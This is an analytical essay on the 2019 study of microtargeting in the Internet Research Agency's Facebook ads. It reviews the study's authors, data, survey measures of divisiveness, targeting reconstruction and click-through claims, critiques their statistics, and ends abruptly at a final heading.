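# The 2019 study of Russia-linked Facebook ads and Manoel Horta Ribeiro's research on AI persuasion

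## Who wrote the study, and which ads it examined

Between 2015 and 2017, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency (IRA) posed as American activists and bought several thousand Facebook ads, many of them about disputes over race, policing, immigration and guns. *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (2019), by Filipe N. Ribeiro, Koustuv Saha and colleagues, examined how far the IRA had relied on microtargeting, which means choosing a narrow audience by personal attributes. The researchers were looking for a form of abuse in which an advertiser sends people on one side of a divisive issue messages that feed their grievances, and keeps those messages away from anyone likely to report them. They surveyed 2,886 Americans about the ads and used Facebook's own advertising software to reconstruct the audiences the IRA had chosen.

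### The authors, and a mistaken attribution

The study has nine authors. Filipe N. Ribeiro, of the federal universities of Ouro Preto and Minas Gerais in Brazil, and Koustuv Saha, of Georgia Tech, contributed equally. Mahmoudreza Babaei, Johnnatan Messias and Krishna P. Gummadi worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. Lucas Henrique and Fabrício Benevenuto were at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), Oana Goga was at Université Grenoble Alpes in France, and Elissa M. Redmiles was at the University of Maryland. They presented the paper in Atlanta in January 2019 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The published proceedings (2019) list Henrique as Lucas Henrique C. Lima.

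Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a Princeton computer scientist who has run experiments on how well AI language models persuade people, is not among the nine people named on the study's title page. The study does not appear in Horta Ribeiro's curriculum vitae, which lists only "Selected Publications", or in the longer list kept by Horta Ribeiro's Princeton University lab. The lab's list goes back to 2018, and its only entry for 2019 is a paper on how messages become distorted as they spread.

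The two researchers are easy to confuse because they share a surname and a university. Horta Ribeiro took a bachelor's degree at UFMG in 2017 and a master's there in 2019, and three of the researchers on the Facebook study also worked or studied there. A year after the Facebook paper, Horta Ribeiro published on a related subject at the same conference. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) traced people who commented on 349 channels and found that many moved over the years from milder political channels to white-supremacist ones. Horta Ribeiro did most of that work while at UFMG, but none of the four co-authors had worked on the Facebook study.

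Citation habits add to the confusion. *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (Silva, Giovanini and colleagues, 2020), which analysed the same ads, refers to the earlier study as "Ribeiro et al.", and Horta Ribeiro's papers cite Horta Ribeiro's own work the same way. Library catalogues can also drop "Horta" from the surname. One from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics files *What Do Fact Checkers Fact-check When?* (2021) under R, for "Ribeiro, Manoel Horta".

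Goga and Benevenuto co-wrote that last paper with Horta Ribeiro. It was later retitled *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (Horta Ribeiro, Zannettou and colleagues, 2021), and it compared 879 fact-checks of COVID-19 claims with Google search traffic to see whether fact-checkers had dealt with the false claims that people were looking up. Often they had not. Horta Ribeiro has therefore worked on misinformation with two of the Facebook study's nine authors, but only after that study had appeared and on a different question.

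By then Horta Ribeiro had left Brazil for the Swiss university EPFL, where they finished a doctorate under Robert West in 2024. *Manoel Horta Ribeiro, expert in social computing, joins the faculty* (Schwarz, 2025) describes research built largely on field experiments. The research includes a trial with Reddit of guidance shown to people as they write posts, work on YouTube's recommendations and the effects of banning influential accounts, and, more recently, work on generative AI.

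### The Internet Research Agency

The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, described the IRA as a St Petersburg organisation that had run influence campaigns for the Kremlin since at least 2013. (The abstract of the Facebook study misnames it the "Intelligence Research Agency".) Yevgeniy Prigozhin, a businessman whose company held catering contracts with the Russian government, funded and directed the IRA. Press reports used by the committee put the staff at around 400 in 2015, working 12-hour shifts under quotas. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments in a shift. The non-political posts made an invented person look real, so that a political message could pass unnoticed among posts about cakes or music.

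In 2014 the IRA sent two operatives to the United States to gather intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the IRA then tried to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election, at the Kremlin's direction. But most of what the IRA published was about neither candidate. Of 1,519 ads that people saw before the election, 77 mentioned Clinton or Trump. In its summary of the report, *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), the committee said the operation focused mainly on existing tensions over race, immigration and gun rights.

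Paid ads were a small part of the IRA's work. Facebook said the IRA spent about $100,000 on them over two years. The wider operation it belonged to, which also worked inside Russia and in other countries, had a budget of about $1.25 million a month. The IRA bought nearly 3,400 ads, while the Senate Intelligence Committee counted more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. The committee judged that the ads were "not key" to the IRA's activity and that the focus on them had drawn attention away from the unpaid posts.

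Some of the ads, though, invited people to follow a page that the IRA ran under a false identity, and followers then received the IRA's ordinary posts at no further cost to the IRA. Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 84% of the ads led to Facebook pages. The ads often served more to recruit an audience for later posts than to persuade people directly, and a study of the ads alone leaves those posts out.

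### How an advertiser buys a targeted ad

An advertiser on Facebook supplies an image, some text and a landing page, which opens when someone follows the ad's link, and then chooses an audience. At the time of the study, advertisers could upload people's names, phone numbers or email addresses and have Facebook show the ad to those people. They could also ask for a "look-alike" audience of people who resembled their customers or the followers of their Facebook page. Advertisers without a list could select people by age, gender, location, language, political leaning, income, habits such as business travel, and interests, of which Facebook offered more than 240,000.

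The advertiser can combine attributes into a targeting formula, using them to include or exclude people. For example, a formula might target women over 40 in Ohio who are interested in gun rights but not hunting. Facebook estimates how many active users fit the formula before the advertiser pays anything. These free estimates later allowed the researchers to examine the IRA's audiences without running any ads.

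A formula settles only who may see an ad. Facebook's systems determine who among those people actually sees it, and the company then reports the results in a few standard measures. Definitions appear in Meta's *Ad Insights*, the documentation that Facebook's parent company provides for advertisers:

- An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen. If the same person sees the ad four times, that makes four impressions.
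- Reach is the number of accounts that saw the ad at least once.
- A click is a click on the ad. Meta has a separate count for clicks on links, so a click need not mean a visit to the landing page.
- The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. An ad that appears 2,000 times and draws 100 clicks has a CTR of 5%.

Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues describe impressions as the number of users who spent some time looking at an ad. That is wrong by Meta's definition, and it affects how their figures should be read, because the number of impressions can be several times the number of people who saw the ad.

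### The released ads

Facebook identified the ads in an internal search and gave them to Congress. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published them on 10 May 2018. In *Schiff Statement on Release of Facebook Advertisements* (2018), Adam Schiff, the committee's senior Democrat, said the release fulfilled a promise that the committee's leaders from both parties had made the year before. The Democrats explained in *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online* that Congress lacked the technical expertise to analyse the data fully, and they hoped journalists and academics would do so. They counted 3,519 ads, up from an earlier 3,393 because Facebook had found more. Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues counted 3,517, as did Silva and colleagues, a difference too small to matter. The release excluded about 80,000 unpaid posts.

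According to PBS's *House Democrats release more than 3500 Facebook ads created by Russians*, most of the ads argued for or against issues such as immigration, gay and transgender rights, and gun ownership. Many played on racial division, some by attacking police brutality and others by disparaging the Black Lives Matter movement. A few promoted Trump or Bernie Sanders, Clinton's Democratic rival, and hardly any supported Clinton.

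The release was valuable to researchers because it gave details of each ad beyond its image and text. These included the landing page, the price in roubles, the impressions, the clicks, the start and end dates, and the targeting formula, which outsiders seldom see. The ads ran from June 2015 to August 2017. The IRA created 617 of them in 2015, 1,867 in 2016 and 1,033 in 2017, so the campaign continued after the election. Facebook estimated, in modelling cited by the Senate committee, that 56% of all impressions came after election day.

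The average ad cost $34.50 and received 11,536 impressions and 1,062 clicks. Across all the ads, that is about 40 million impressions. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one of the ads, an average of three to four impressions per person.

The reported average cost of $34.50 per ad is probably too high for the full set of 3,517 ads. It would put total spending at about $121,000, well above Facebook's figure of $100,000. The group averages in Silva and colleagues imply a total of about 5.8 million roubles for the 3,286 ads they kept, or about $94,000 at the exchange rate that Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues used. When Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the ads that apparently never ran, average impressions rise by 43%, to 16,482, and average clicks rise by a similar proportion, to 1,521, but average cost rises by only 10%, to $38. Ads that never ran should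 have cost nothing, so the $34.50 probably leaves many of them out already.

More than a quarter of the ads never ran and had no impressions, clicks or cost. The Senate committee likewise reported that nobody ever saw roughly 25% of them. A tenth of the ads, a few hundred in all, accounted for 85% of the spending, 72% of the impressions and 69% of the clicks. The most widely shown ad had about 1.3 million impressions. One page, Brown United Front, accounted for 14.3% of all impressions in the dataset. An average is therefore a somewhat misleading description of a typical IRA ad, since most reached few people or never appeared.

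### The 905 and the 485

Because of this lopsidedness, the researchers gave more attention to a subset they called the high-impact ads. They ranked all the ads by cost, impressions, clicks and CTR, then combined the top 10% of each ranking. An ad needed to rank highly on only one measure, so the set can include an ad that few people saw but a large share of them clicked. The set contains 905 of the 3,517 ads, compared with about 1,400 if the four lists had not overlapped. These 905 ads account for 88.5% of the cost, 83.9% of the impressions and 81.8% of the clicks.

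Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues say the 905 ads make up 27.7% of the dataset, but 905 out of 3,517 is 25.7%. A wrong digit is more likely than a different total, because 27.7% would imply a dataset of about 3,270 ads, a number they never mention. None of their later results depends on this percentage.

The researchers kept the 485 of the 905 ads that ran before the 2016 election, partly because people had to inspect each ad by hand and survey respondents had to read it. The 485 make up just under 14% of the released ads and are far from a random sample, since they were chosen for how much they cost or how well they performed. That makes sense if the aim is to study what Americans were most likely to encounter before they voted. But the survey answers therefore describe the IRA's most prominent pre-election ads and may not hold for the rest, including everything it ran after November 2016.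 The researchers also state that all further analysis concerns the 485, yet several of their counts of how the IRA used targeting are based on the full 905.

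## How liberals and conservatives reacted to the ads

Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues call an ad divisive if people with different political views react to it differently. In 2018, they ran three online surveys, with 2,886 respondents in total, to measure the divisiveness of the 485 high-impact ads that ran before the 2016 election. Each respondent saw ten ads and then answered demographic questions. About 40% of respondents were liberal, 40% conservative and 20% moderate or neutral. Each survey had at least 730 respondents, enough for 15 answers per ad.

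The surveys dealt with three different reactions:

- Reporting: respondents said whether they would report the ad to the platform. Those who would then picked a reason from a list that matched Facebook's own reporting menu.
- Approval: respondents said whether they approved or disapproved of the ad's message, and how strongly. The researchers scored the answers from −2 (strong disapproval) to +2 (strong approval).
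- False claims: respondents copied out any phrases that made a factual claim, then marked each one as true, false or uncertain.

The respondents belonged to a Survey Sampling International panel, whose members sign up to take surveys for rewards such as gift cards. The respondents matched the US population to within 5% on demographics, but they were not a random sample. Elissa M. Redmiles, one of the study's nine authors, has tested a panel from the same company. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, she, Kross and colleagues put the same questions about online security and privacy to 428 panel members, 480 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a website for small paid tasks) and 3,000 people by telephone. The telephone sample was random and served as the benchmark. The panel closely matched the census on age, race, gender and income, yet its answers were slightly further from the benchmark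 than those of the Mechanical Turk workers. A panel can evidently match the country's demographics and still answer differently, although this may not apply to questions about politics.

### Two measures of divisiveness

The researchers calculated two numbers for each ad in each survey. The first is a ratio of standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average:

within-group divisiveness = standard deviation of one group's answers ÷ standard deviation of everyone's answers

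A value below 1 for liberals means that liberals agreed with one another more than respondents as a whole did. The other number compares the two sides directly:

between-group divisiveness = gap between the liberal and conservative averages ÷ largest possible gap

This runs from 0, when both sides give the same average answer, to 1, when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose six liberals, six conservatives and three moderates see an invented ad for a protest march. One liberal, four conservatives and one moderate would report it. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the liberal average is 1/6, or 0.17, and the conservative average is 4/6, or 0.67. The largest possible gap is 1, so between-group divisiveness is 0.50.

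For yes-or-no answers, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. Six of the 15 people would report the ad, so p is 0.4 and the overall standard deviation is 0.49. The standard deviation is 0.37 among the liberals and 0.47 among the conservatives. Dividing these by 0.49 gives a within-group divisiveness of 0.76 for liberals and 0.96 for conservatives.

The conservatives' value is close to 1 even though the two sides plainly differ, so within-group divisiveness is not a very sensitive test of whether ideology matters. The between-group figure is a more direct test, but it is based on so few people that if one conservative had said no instead of yes, it would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.33.

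### What respondents thought of the ads

For 73% of the ads, at least 20% of respondents (three of the 15 per ad) said they would report them. The most common reasons were that an ad was offensive (25%), violent or prohibited (15%), or misleading (15%). In another 61 responses, people wrote their own reasons. About a fifth of these were that the ad incited racism, and 5% were that it created division.

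Telling a researcher who asks that you would report an ad is easier than reporting one while scrolling through Facebook. Still, according to Axios' *10 million people saw Facebook Russia ads* (2017), about 8 million people a day reported ads to Facebook, and the company gave this volume as a reason it struggled to catch every bad ad. Facebook also said that many of the Russian ads had not broken its content rules, so reporting them would not necessarily have led to their removal.

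People liked more of the ads than one might expect from the reporting survey. Eighty-seven percent of the ads received approval from at least 20% of respondents, and 63% received disapproval from at least 20%, so at least half of the ads must have received both.

In the third survey, at least one person saw a false claim in 433 of the 485 ads, or 89%. The survey recorded what people believed to be false, and nobody checked the claims, so this doesn't show that 89% of the ads contained one. Some of the phrases that respondents marked were opinions or slogans, such as "Anti-immigration is the only salvation!" The threshold of one person is also low. If each of 23 people had a 10% chance of marking something false in an ad, at least one of them would do so for 91% of ads. With a threshold of a tenth of respondents, the share of ads falls to about 45%.

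Three of the study's authors later helped write *Analyzing Biases in Perception of Truth in News Stories* (Babaei, Kulshrestha et al.), which surveyed 15,000 people to look for biases in how users judge whether news is true. The researchers studied this because most platforms rely on users' reports to decide what to fact-check first.

The table gives the average divisiveness scores that Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues found across the 485 ads.

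| Average score | Reporting | Approval | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group, liberals | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Within-group, conservatives | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Between-group | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Liberals and conservatives differed most in how much they approved of the ads. The score of 0.34 means that the two groups' averages were about 1.4 points apart on a scale four points wide, which is more than the distance between strong and weak approval. The researchers left out neutral answers when they calculated these averages, so the score describes only people who approved or disapproved. The gap would be smaller if neutral answers counted as zeros.

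Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that about 20% of the ads had between-group divisiveness above 0.5, which they call severe. They do not say which survey this figure comes from. It is most likely the approval survey, which has the highest average and the widest spread. It cannot be the false-claims survey, because scores with an average of 0.17 and the reported standard deviation of 0.14 can exceed 0.5 in at most 15% of cases.

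The within-group scores are less impressive. The researchers read any average below 1 as a sign of high agreement within each side, but liberals scored 0.92 on approval, which means they disagreed among themselves about which ads to approve of almost as much as the whole sample did. Conservatives, at 0.98, were even closer to the whole sample. Liberals had a low score of 0.66 on false claims, but this may partly come from ads in which no liberal saw anything false, because the measure counts those ads as perfect agreement.

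### Ads that split the groups, and ads that did not

One of the clearest splits was over an ad that protested hostile media coverage of Muslims and ended "STOP SCAPEGOATING MUSLIMS!" Liberals approved of it and conservatives disapproved, and in the reporting survey, mostly conservatives said they would report it. An ad for a Confederate pride page on Instagram said that the Confederate flag had nothing to do with racism. Conservatives approved of that ad and liberals disapproved. Mostly liberals said they would report an ad that compared illegal immigrants to parasites.

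Liberals and conservatives responded similarly to other ads. Both approved of a Martin Luther King quotation about love driving out hate and of an ad that read "Join Us! Support The Police!", and both disapproved of the slogan about anti-immigration and salvation. An organisation trying to build an audience had reasons to run some agreeable ads, and high-impact ads were not always divisive.

The researchers were careless with some of their examples. To illustrate the split over reporting, they quote an ad asking Texans why they did not want "illegals" in the state and another claiming that the police were out of control. Their own table lists these ads among those that both liberals and conservatives reported.

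They also write that for more than half of the ads, the two sides "completely disagreed" about reporting, meaning that one side reported the ad more often than its own median rate and the other side reported it less often than its own. If the two sides' answers were unrelated, this would still happen for about half of the ads. A result slightly above 50% therefore suggests that liberals' reactions were a poor guide to conservatives' reactions, which is a much weaker claim than complete disagreement.

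### How much of the difference could be chance

Between-group divisiveness is biased upward in small samples. It ignores the direction of a gap, so a chance gap in favour of liberals on one ad does not cancel out a chance gap in favour of conservatives on another. Both raise the average, which would be above zero even if ideology had no effect.

How far above depends on how many people each score is based on. In the first draft of the paper, from August 2018, Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues report an average of 24 answers per ad for approval and 23 for false claims. Those two surveys would have needed about 2,280 of the 2,886 respondents, so the reporting survey probably had close to the minimum of 15 answers per ad. With liberals and conservatives at 40% each, that is six of each per ad, or perhaps eight for some ads.

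The researchers do not estimate what chance alone would produce, so the calculations that follow are not theirs. Suppose that exactly 30% of liberals and 30% of conservatives would report a certain ad. The true gap is zero. If n people from each side answer, the gap between the two samples has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n)

which is 0.26 when n is six and 0.23 when n is eight. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. Chance alone would therefore produce an average score of about 0.21 with six people per side, or 0.18 with eight. The score that the researchers found for reporting was 0.24.

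The real difference is probably larger than 0.03 to 0.06, because on average the squares of real and chance gaps add up, rather than the gaps themselves. The researchers give a standard deviation of 0.18 for the reporting scores, so the average squared score is 0.24² + 0.18², or 0.09. Chance accounts for 0.07 of this with six people per side and 0.05 with eight. The remainder corresponds to a typical real gap of about 14 to 19 percentage points. Liberals and conservatives probably differed over which ads to report, but by much less than the published figures.

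The same approach to approval gives a more favourable answer. An average of 24 answers per ad means about ten liberals and ten conservatives, or about six of each if four in ten were neutral and dropped out. If opinions are evenly spread over the scores −2, −1, +1 and +2, they have a standard deviation of 1.58. The gap expected by chance between the two sides' averages then has a standard deviation of 1.58 × √(2 ÷ n), where n is the number of people per side. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by the four-point range gives an average score of 0.14 for ten people per side and 0.18 for six. The actual score was 0.34, roughly twice as high. Only about 1% to 2% of ads would score above 0.5 by chance, so if the "severe" fifth of the ads comes from the approval survey, most of those ads did divide people.

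If a tenth of each side saw something false in an ad, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.11 with nine people per side. The actual score for false claims was 0.17, so there may be a real difference between the sides, but not a large one.

Reporting is therefore the weakest of the three results, and several of the paper's supporting findings have the same problem. The first draft says about half the ads had a reporting score of 0.2 or higher, but about a third would reach that level with six people per side and no real difference between the sides. Small groups also tend to lower the within-group scores, because a handful of people often vary less than the larger pool they come from. Six people who report ads at the same 30% rate as everyone else would have an average within-group score of around 0.88 to 0.93, depending on which standard deviation formula the researchers used. The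 published scores of 0.87 and 0.90 are hardly different from that.

The example ads for reporting also need some caution, because the researchers chose those with the largest differences between liberals and conservatives. This favours ads whose few respondents happened to give lopsided answers, which might explain why an ad saying that Black intelligence is widely feared in America appears among those that mainly liberals reported. Noise in the scores for individual ads also affects the correlation between people's reactions and the audiences that the IRA chose.

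Totals across all the ads are much more reliable, since the reporting survey collected more than 7,000 answers. The RAND report *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020) separately supports the finding on approval. It describes a randomised controlled trial in which real Russian propaganda drew strong partisan responses, and some audiences found it likeable.

### Comparisons the surveys leave out

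Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues showed respondents only IRA ads, with no ordinary campaign ads for comparison, so the scores cannot establish that the IRA's ads were unusually divisive. A typical American ad about gun control or abortion might have divided people just as much. The surveys also measured reactions, which are not direct evidence of what the IRA intended.

A more serious gap is that the researchers compared people by ideology but not by race, although many of the ads dealt with police violence, Black identity or the Confederate flag. The abstract refers to different reactions among "different socially salient groups", but the paper gives results only for liberals and conservatives. This design made it impossible to compare reactions by race for each ad, because a representative sample of 15 people includes only about two Black Americans. A Black liberal and a white liberal could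 have had opposite reactions to an ad about a police shooting, and both answers would have gone into the same average.

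## How the ads were targeted, and what the targeting shows

The surveys left out race, but race mattered a great deal in how the IRA chose its audiences. Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues examined the targeting formulas of the 905 high-impact ads and found that the most common attributes were interests in African-American history and the African-American civil rights movement. These appeared in 295 ads, about a third of the set. Interests such as Mexico, "Hispanidad" and Latin hip hop were also common.

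### What the IRA put in its formulas

The IRA relied almost entirely on one of Facebook's three targeting methods, choosing people by their attributes, which it did for 895 of the 905 high-impact ads. It used look-alike audiences for 1.1% of them and never used the third method, uploading names, phone numbers or email addresses. The targeting formulas contain 497 different attributes in total, with 39 in the longest formula. In 78% of the ads, the IRA combined at least two interests or behaviours.

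The IRA could have targeted its ads more precisely. For *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018), Speicher, Ali and colleagues, including Filipe N. Ribeiro, took public voter records from North Carolina, which include each voter's race, and uploaded the details of 10,000 Black voters to Facebook. Facebook matched about 6,300 of them to accounts that an advertiser could reach. According to Facebook's data, 82.5% of those people had an "African American affinity".

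Facebook let advertisers target "ethnic affinity", which it described as a measure of interest in content about an ethnic community, rather than race. Advertisers could also use ordinary interests as proxies for race. Speicher and colleagues found that 89% of people interested in BlackNews.com had an African-American affinity, compared with 16% of US Facebook users. An interest can work as a proxy even if Facebook is wrong about who has it. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, found that the people Facebook listed as interested in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club* were predominantly Black, probably because Facebook had confused the film with a radio show of the same name.

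It is less clear that the audiences were small. Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues define microtargeting as targeting tens to thousands of people, but they do not report how many people fit each formula. Some interests were very broad. Speicher and colleagues obtained an estimate from Facebook that about 5.7 million Americans had an interest in Islam. A long list of interests does not necessarily narrow an audience either, because an advertiser can include people who have any one of them.

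### The suggestion tool

When an advertiser entered an interest, Facebook also suggested others whose audiences had a similar make-up. For Townhall.com, a conservative site whose audience was 79.5% "very conservative", it suggested RedState (84.3%) and The Daily Caller (67.1%), among others. An advertiser could follow the suggestions to more and more extreme audiences. Speicher and colleagues started from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and in six steps reached "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

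To find out whether the IRA had used Facebook's suggestion tool, Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues collected its suggestions for every attribute in the high-impact ads. They then counted how many suggested attributes appeared together in each ad's targeting formula. About 64% of the ads had at least three. One ad's formula had 13 interests, including Islam, Ramadan and Islamism, and Facebook suggested each of them in response to at least one of the others.

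One would expect this whether or not the IRA used the tool. Someone who wanted to reach Muslims could think of Islam and Ramadan without help, and the tool would connect the two anyway because the same people are interested in both. Comparing these formulas with ones that advertisers had written without the tool would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers had no such comparison. They first describe the 64% as ads that "potentially" used the feature, which is the right wording, but in the conclusion they call the evidence strong.

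### Rebuilding the audiences

The researchers could not see who had received the ads, so they estimated who was eligible to receive them. They entered each targeting formula into Facebook's Marketing API, which lets outside software use the company's advertising tools, to estimate how many monthly users fit it. They then added a condition, such as "liberal", to get a second estimate, and divided the second by the first to get the liberal share of the audience. They looked at political leaning, race, gender, education, income, location and age.

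Several of them had already used this method in an earlier paper, *Media Bias Monitor* (Filipe N. Ribeiro, Henrique and colleagues, 2018), to measure the audiences of 20,448 news outlets. For 32 of these, they compared the political leaning of the Facebook audience with Pew Research Center survey results and found a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. But the percentages sometimes differed widely. Facebook's data put 67% of the audience of Breitbart, a right-wing site, in the most conservative category, while Pew put 48% there. The method is evidently good at ranking audiences but less good at giving exact shares.

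The voter-record experiment gives some idea of how accurate Facebook's racial affinity labels were. They matched the records for 82.5% of the Black voters the experiment could reach, but only 50.8% of the Hispanic voters and 28.8% of the Asian voters. The study's results are therefore more trustworthy for African-Americans than for Hispanics.

For each ad and each group, the researchers calculated a bias score:

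bias score = group's share of the ad's possible audience − group's share of all US Facebook users

If African-Americans make up 40% of an ad's possible audience and 15.5% of US Facebook users, the score is 0.40 − 0.155 = 0.245. A score of zero means that the ad's audience has the same share of African-Americans as Facebook as a whole. (*Media Bias Monitor* also has a "bias score", but that one is a political scale from −2 to 2.)

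About 70% of the high-impact ads had a larger share of African-Americans in their possible audience than the US Facebook average, and 82% had a larger share of liberals. These figures include ads that were only slightly above average. The share of African-Americans was more than 15 percentage points above average for 52% of the ads, and the share of liberals was that far above average for 41%. For African-Americans, this meant at least 30.5% of the audience, about twice the average. The audiences also leaned slightly towards women and people aged 18 to 34.

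The racial results may partly explain the political ones. Among the North Carolina voters that Speicher and colleagues studied, Black voters were 6.4 times as likely as others to have Facebook's "very liberal" label and 7.1 times as likely to have its African-American affinity label. An ad for people interested in Black history would therefore tend to have a liberal audience even if the IRA had not considered ideology.

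Timing also limits the method. The ads became public in May 2018, so the researchers rebuilt the audiences roughly one to three years after the ads ran, when Facebook's users and its guesses about them had changed. Facebook had also withdrawn 11% of the attributes. The researchers usually dropped the missing attribute from the formula, and they left out only six formulas entirely.

A larger uncertainty is who in the possible audience actually saw an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues explain that Facebook decides this partly by predicting who will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. If Black users were the most likely to click on an ad about police violence, Facebook would probably have shown it to them more often than the formula alone would suggest. The bias scores could then understate how far the real audiences differed from the average.

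### Whether the targeting found sympathetic people

Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues next compared the rebuilt audiences with the survey answers to see whether, for example, liberals were less likely to report an ad when its possible audience was more liberal. The table shows each correlation with its square in brackets. The square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other.

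| Group | Reporting | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −0.17 (3%) | 0.41 (17%) |
| Conservatives | −0.15 (2%) | 0.32 (10%) |

All four correlations are in the direction expected from good targeting, and all are statistically significant, but with 485 ads even a correlation of 0.15 is significant. Targeting accounts for almost none of the variation in reporting and a modest part of the variation in approval.

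The true relationships are probably somewhat stronger, because each ad's survey score comes from a handful of people and noise pulls correlations towards zero. But correcting for this would make little difference for reporting. If half of the variation in liberals' reporting rates were noise, a true correlation of −0.24 would be measured as −0.17, and even a correlation of −0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation.

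Ordinary ad targeting could also produce these correlations. An animal charity that advertises to people interested in dogs will find that they like its ads more than other people do. The researchers were interested in a more sinister possibility, that the IRA kept its ads away from people who would report them, but the weak reporting result gives that idea little support. They also used survey answers from liberals and conservatives in general to represent those in each audience, rather than surveying the audiences themselves, although someone interested in the civil rights movement may not react like the average liberal.

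The researchers found no significant correlation for false claims, but they conclude that the IRA targeted people who were less likely to identify false claims. This part of their conclusion is not well supported, because it relies on a graph comparing the targeted population's average responses with those of all respondents, and they report no significance test for the difference.

Sapiezynski and colleagues later misreported the finding as well. They wrote that people whose ethnicity matched an ad's targeting were less likely to report the ad or find misinformation in it, but the 2019 study compared people by ideology, not ethnicity.

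### Were the ads ten times as effective?

According to the study, the IRA's ads were ten times as effective as a typical Facebook ad. Their mean and median click-through rates were both 10.8%, compared with an average of 0.9% in a 2017 report by WordStream, an online marketing company.

The figure for the IRA ads' click-through rate is reasonably reliable. The researchers left out ads with no clicks, impressions or cost, which could have inflated it. But Dutt, Deb and Ferrara (2018), in *Senator, We Sell Ads*, included every ad with at least one impression and still got a median of 10.24%. Dividing average clicks per ad by average impressions per ad gives 9.2%.

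The benchmark is less suitable. WordStream took its figures from 256 American clients who spent a total of $553,000 from November 2016 to January 2017. Most were small or medium-sized businesses in fields such as insurance, retail and home improvement, and hardly any were non-profits. The IRA mostly advertised Facebook pages about identity and politics, which users could follow for free. It would be fairer to compare its ads with those that real activist groups ran for their own pages.

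The comparison also depends on what counts as a click. In *Link Clicks Updates* (Lu, 2016), a post on its developer blog, Facebook explained that its count of all clicks could include page likes, comments and responses to events. WordStream counted all clicks. Dutt and colleagues treat the IRA's clicks as link clicks. If that is right, the real gap would be even wider than tenfold. If the IRA's figures also include every kind of click, many of them may be page likes.

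Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues take the high rate as a sign of efficient targeting, but nobody showed the same ads to an untargeted audience, so the rate could equally be due to the content, the kind of page advertised or Facebook's choice of whom to show the ads to. One group of the IRA's ads suggests that targeting alone was not enough to produce a high rate. These ads led to musicfb.info, a site that invited people to install a browser extension, and received 85 clicks from 24,623 impressions, a rate of 0.35%, which is well below WordStream's average.

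Silva and colleagues found that spending was the best predictor of whether an ad would be among those with the most total clicks. Their top group of 432 ads averaged 21 times as many clicks as the rest, but also about 18 times as many impressions, so the click-through rates of the two groups were not far apart (9.6% and 8.0%). Ads with many clicks also had a more positive tone, whereas Dutt and colleagues found a less positive tone in ads with high click-through rates. What makes an IRA ad "effective" evidently depends on the measure used.

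None of these measures shows that an ad changed anyone's mind. People click on things they already agree with, and some click to argue. Ladislav Bittman, a defector from Soviet disinformation work whom Silva and colleagues cite, said the KGB's propagandists made a similar mistake, judging a campaign largely by the attention it attracted and less by whether it had the desired effect.

### Evidence on persuasion

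The best evidence on whether the IRA influenced Americans comes from Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the IRA's posts and changes in users' views on issues, polarization or votes.

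One likely reason is that few people saw much of this material. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans, most of whom presumably supported Trump already, were exposed to about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents.

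Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied Twitter users who had interacted with IRA accounts and found no evidence of a substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. They suggest that the accounts mostly reached people who were already highly polarized, and they acknowledge that their data, from a year after the election, cannot show whether the IRA influenced the 2016 result. However, *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted, and in what tone, after IRA accounts contacted them, though the working paper describes this as a correlation.

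These results make large effects from the Facebook ads less likely but do not rule them out. The Twitter studies covered unpaid posts, which people mostly saw because someone they followed had shared them. On Facebook, the IRA paid to choose its audience, and it mostly chose audiences with more African-Americans and liberals than average, not strong Republicans. If the IRA hoped to discourage Black Americans from voting, a study in which most of the exposure fell on Republicans would be poorly suited to detecting that effect.

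Targeting can help in principle. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite an experiment by Tappin and others in which issue ads matched to people's demographics and psychological traits did up to 70% better than the best single message for everyone. But the experimenters had tested their messages on the relevant groups beforehand, and the released data show no sign that the IRA did comparable testing.

### Reviewing ads and restricting targeting

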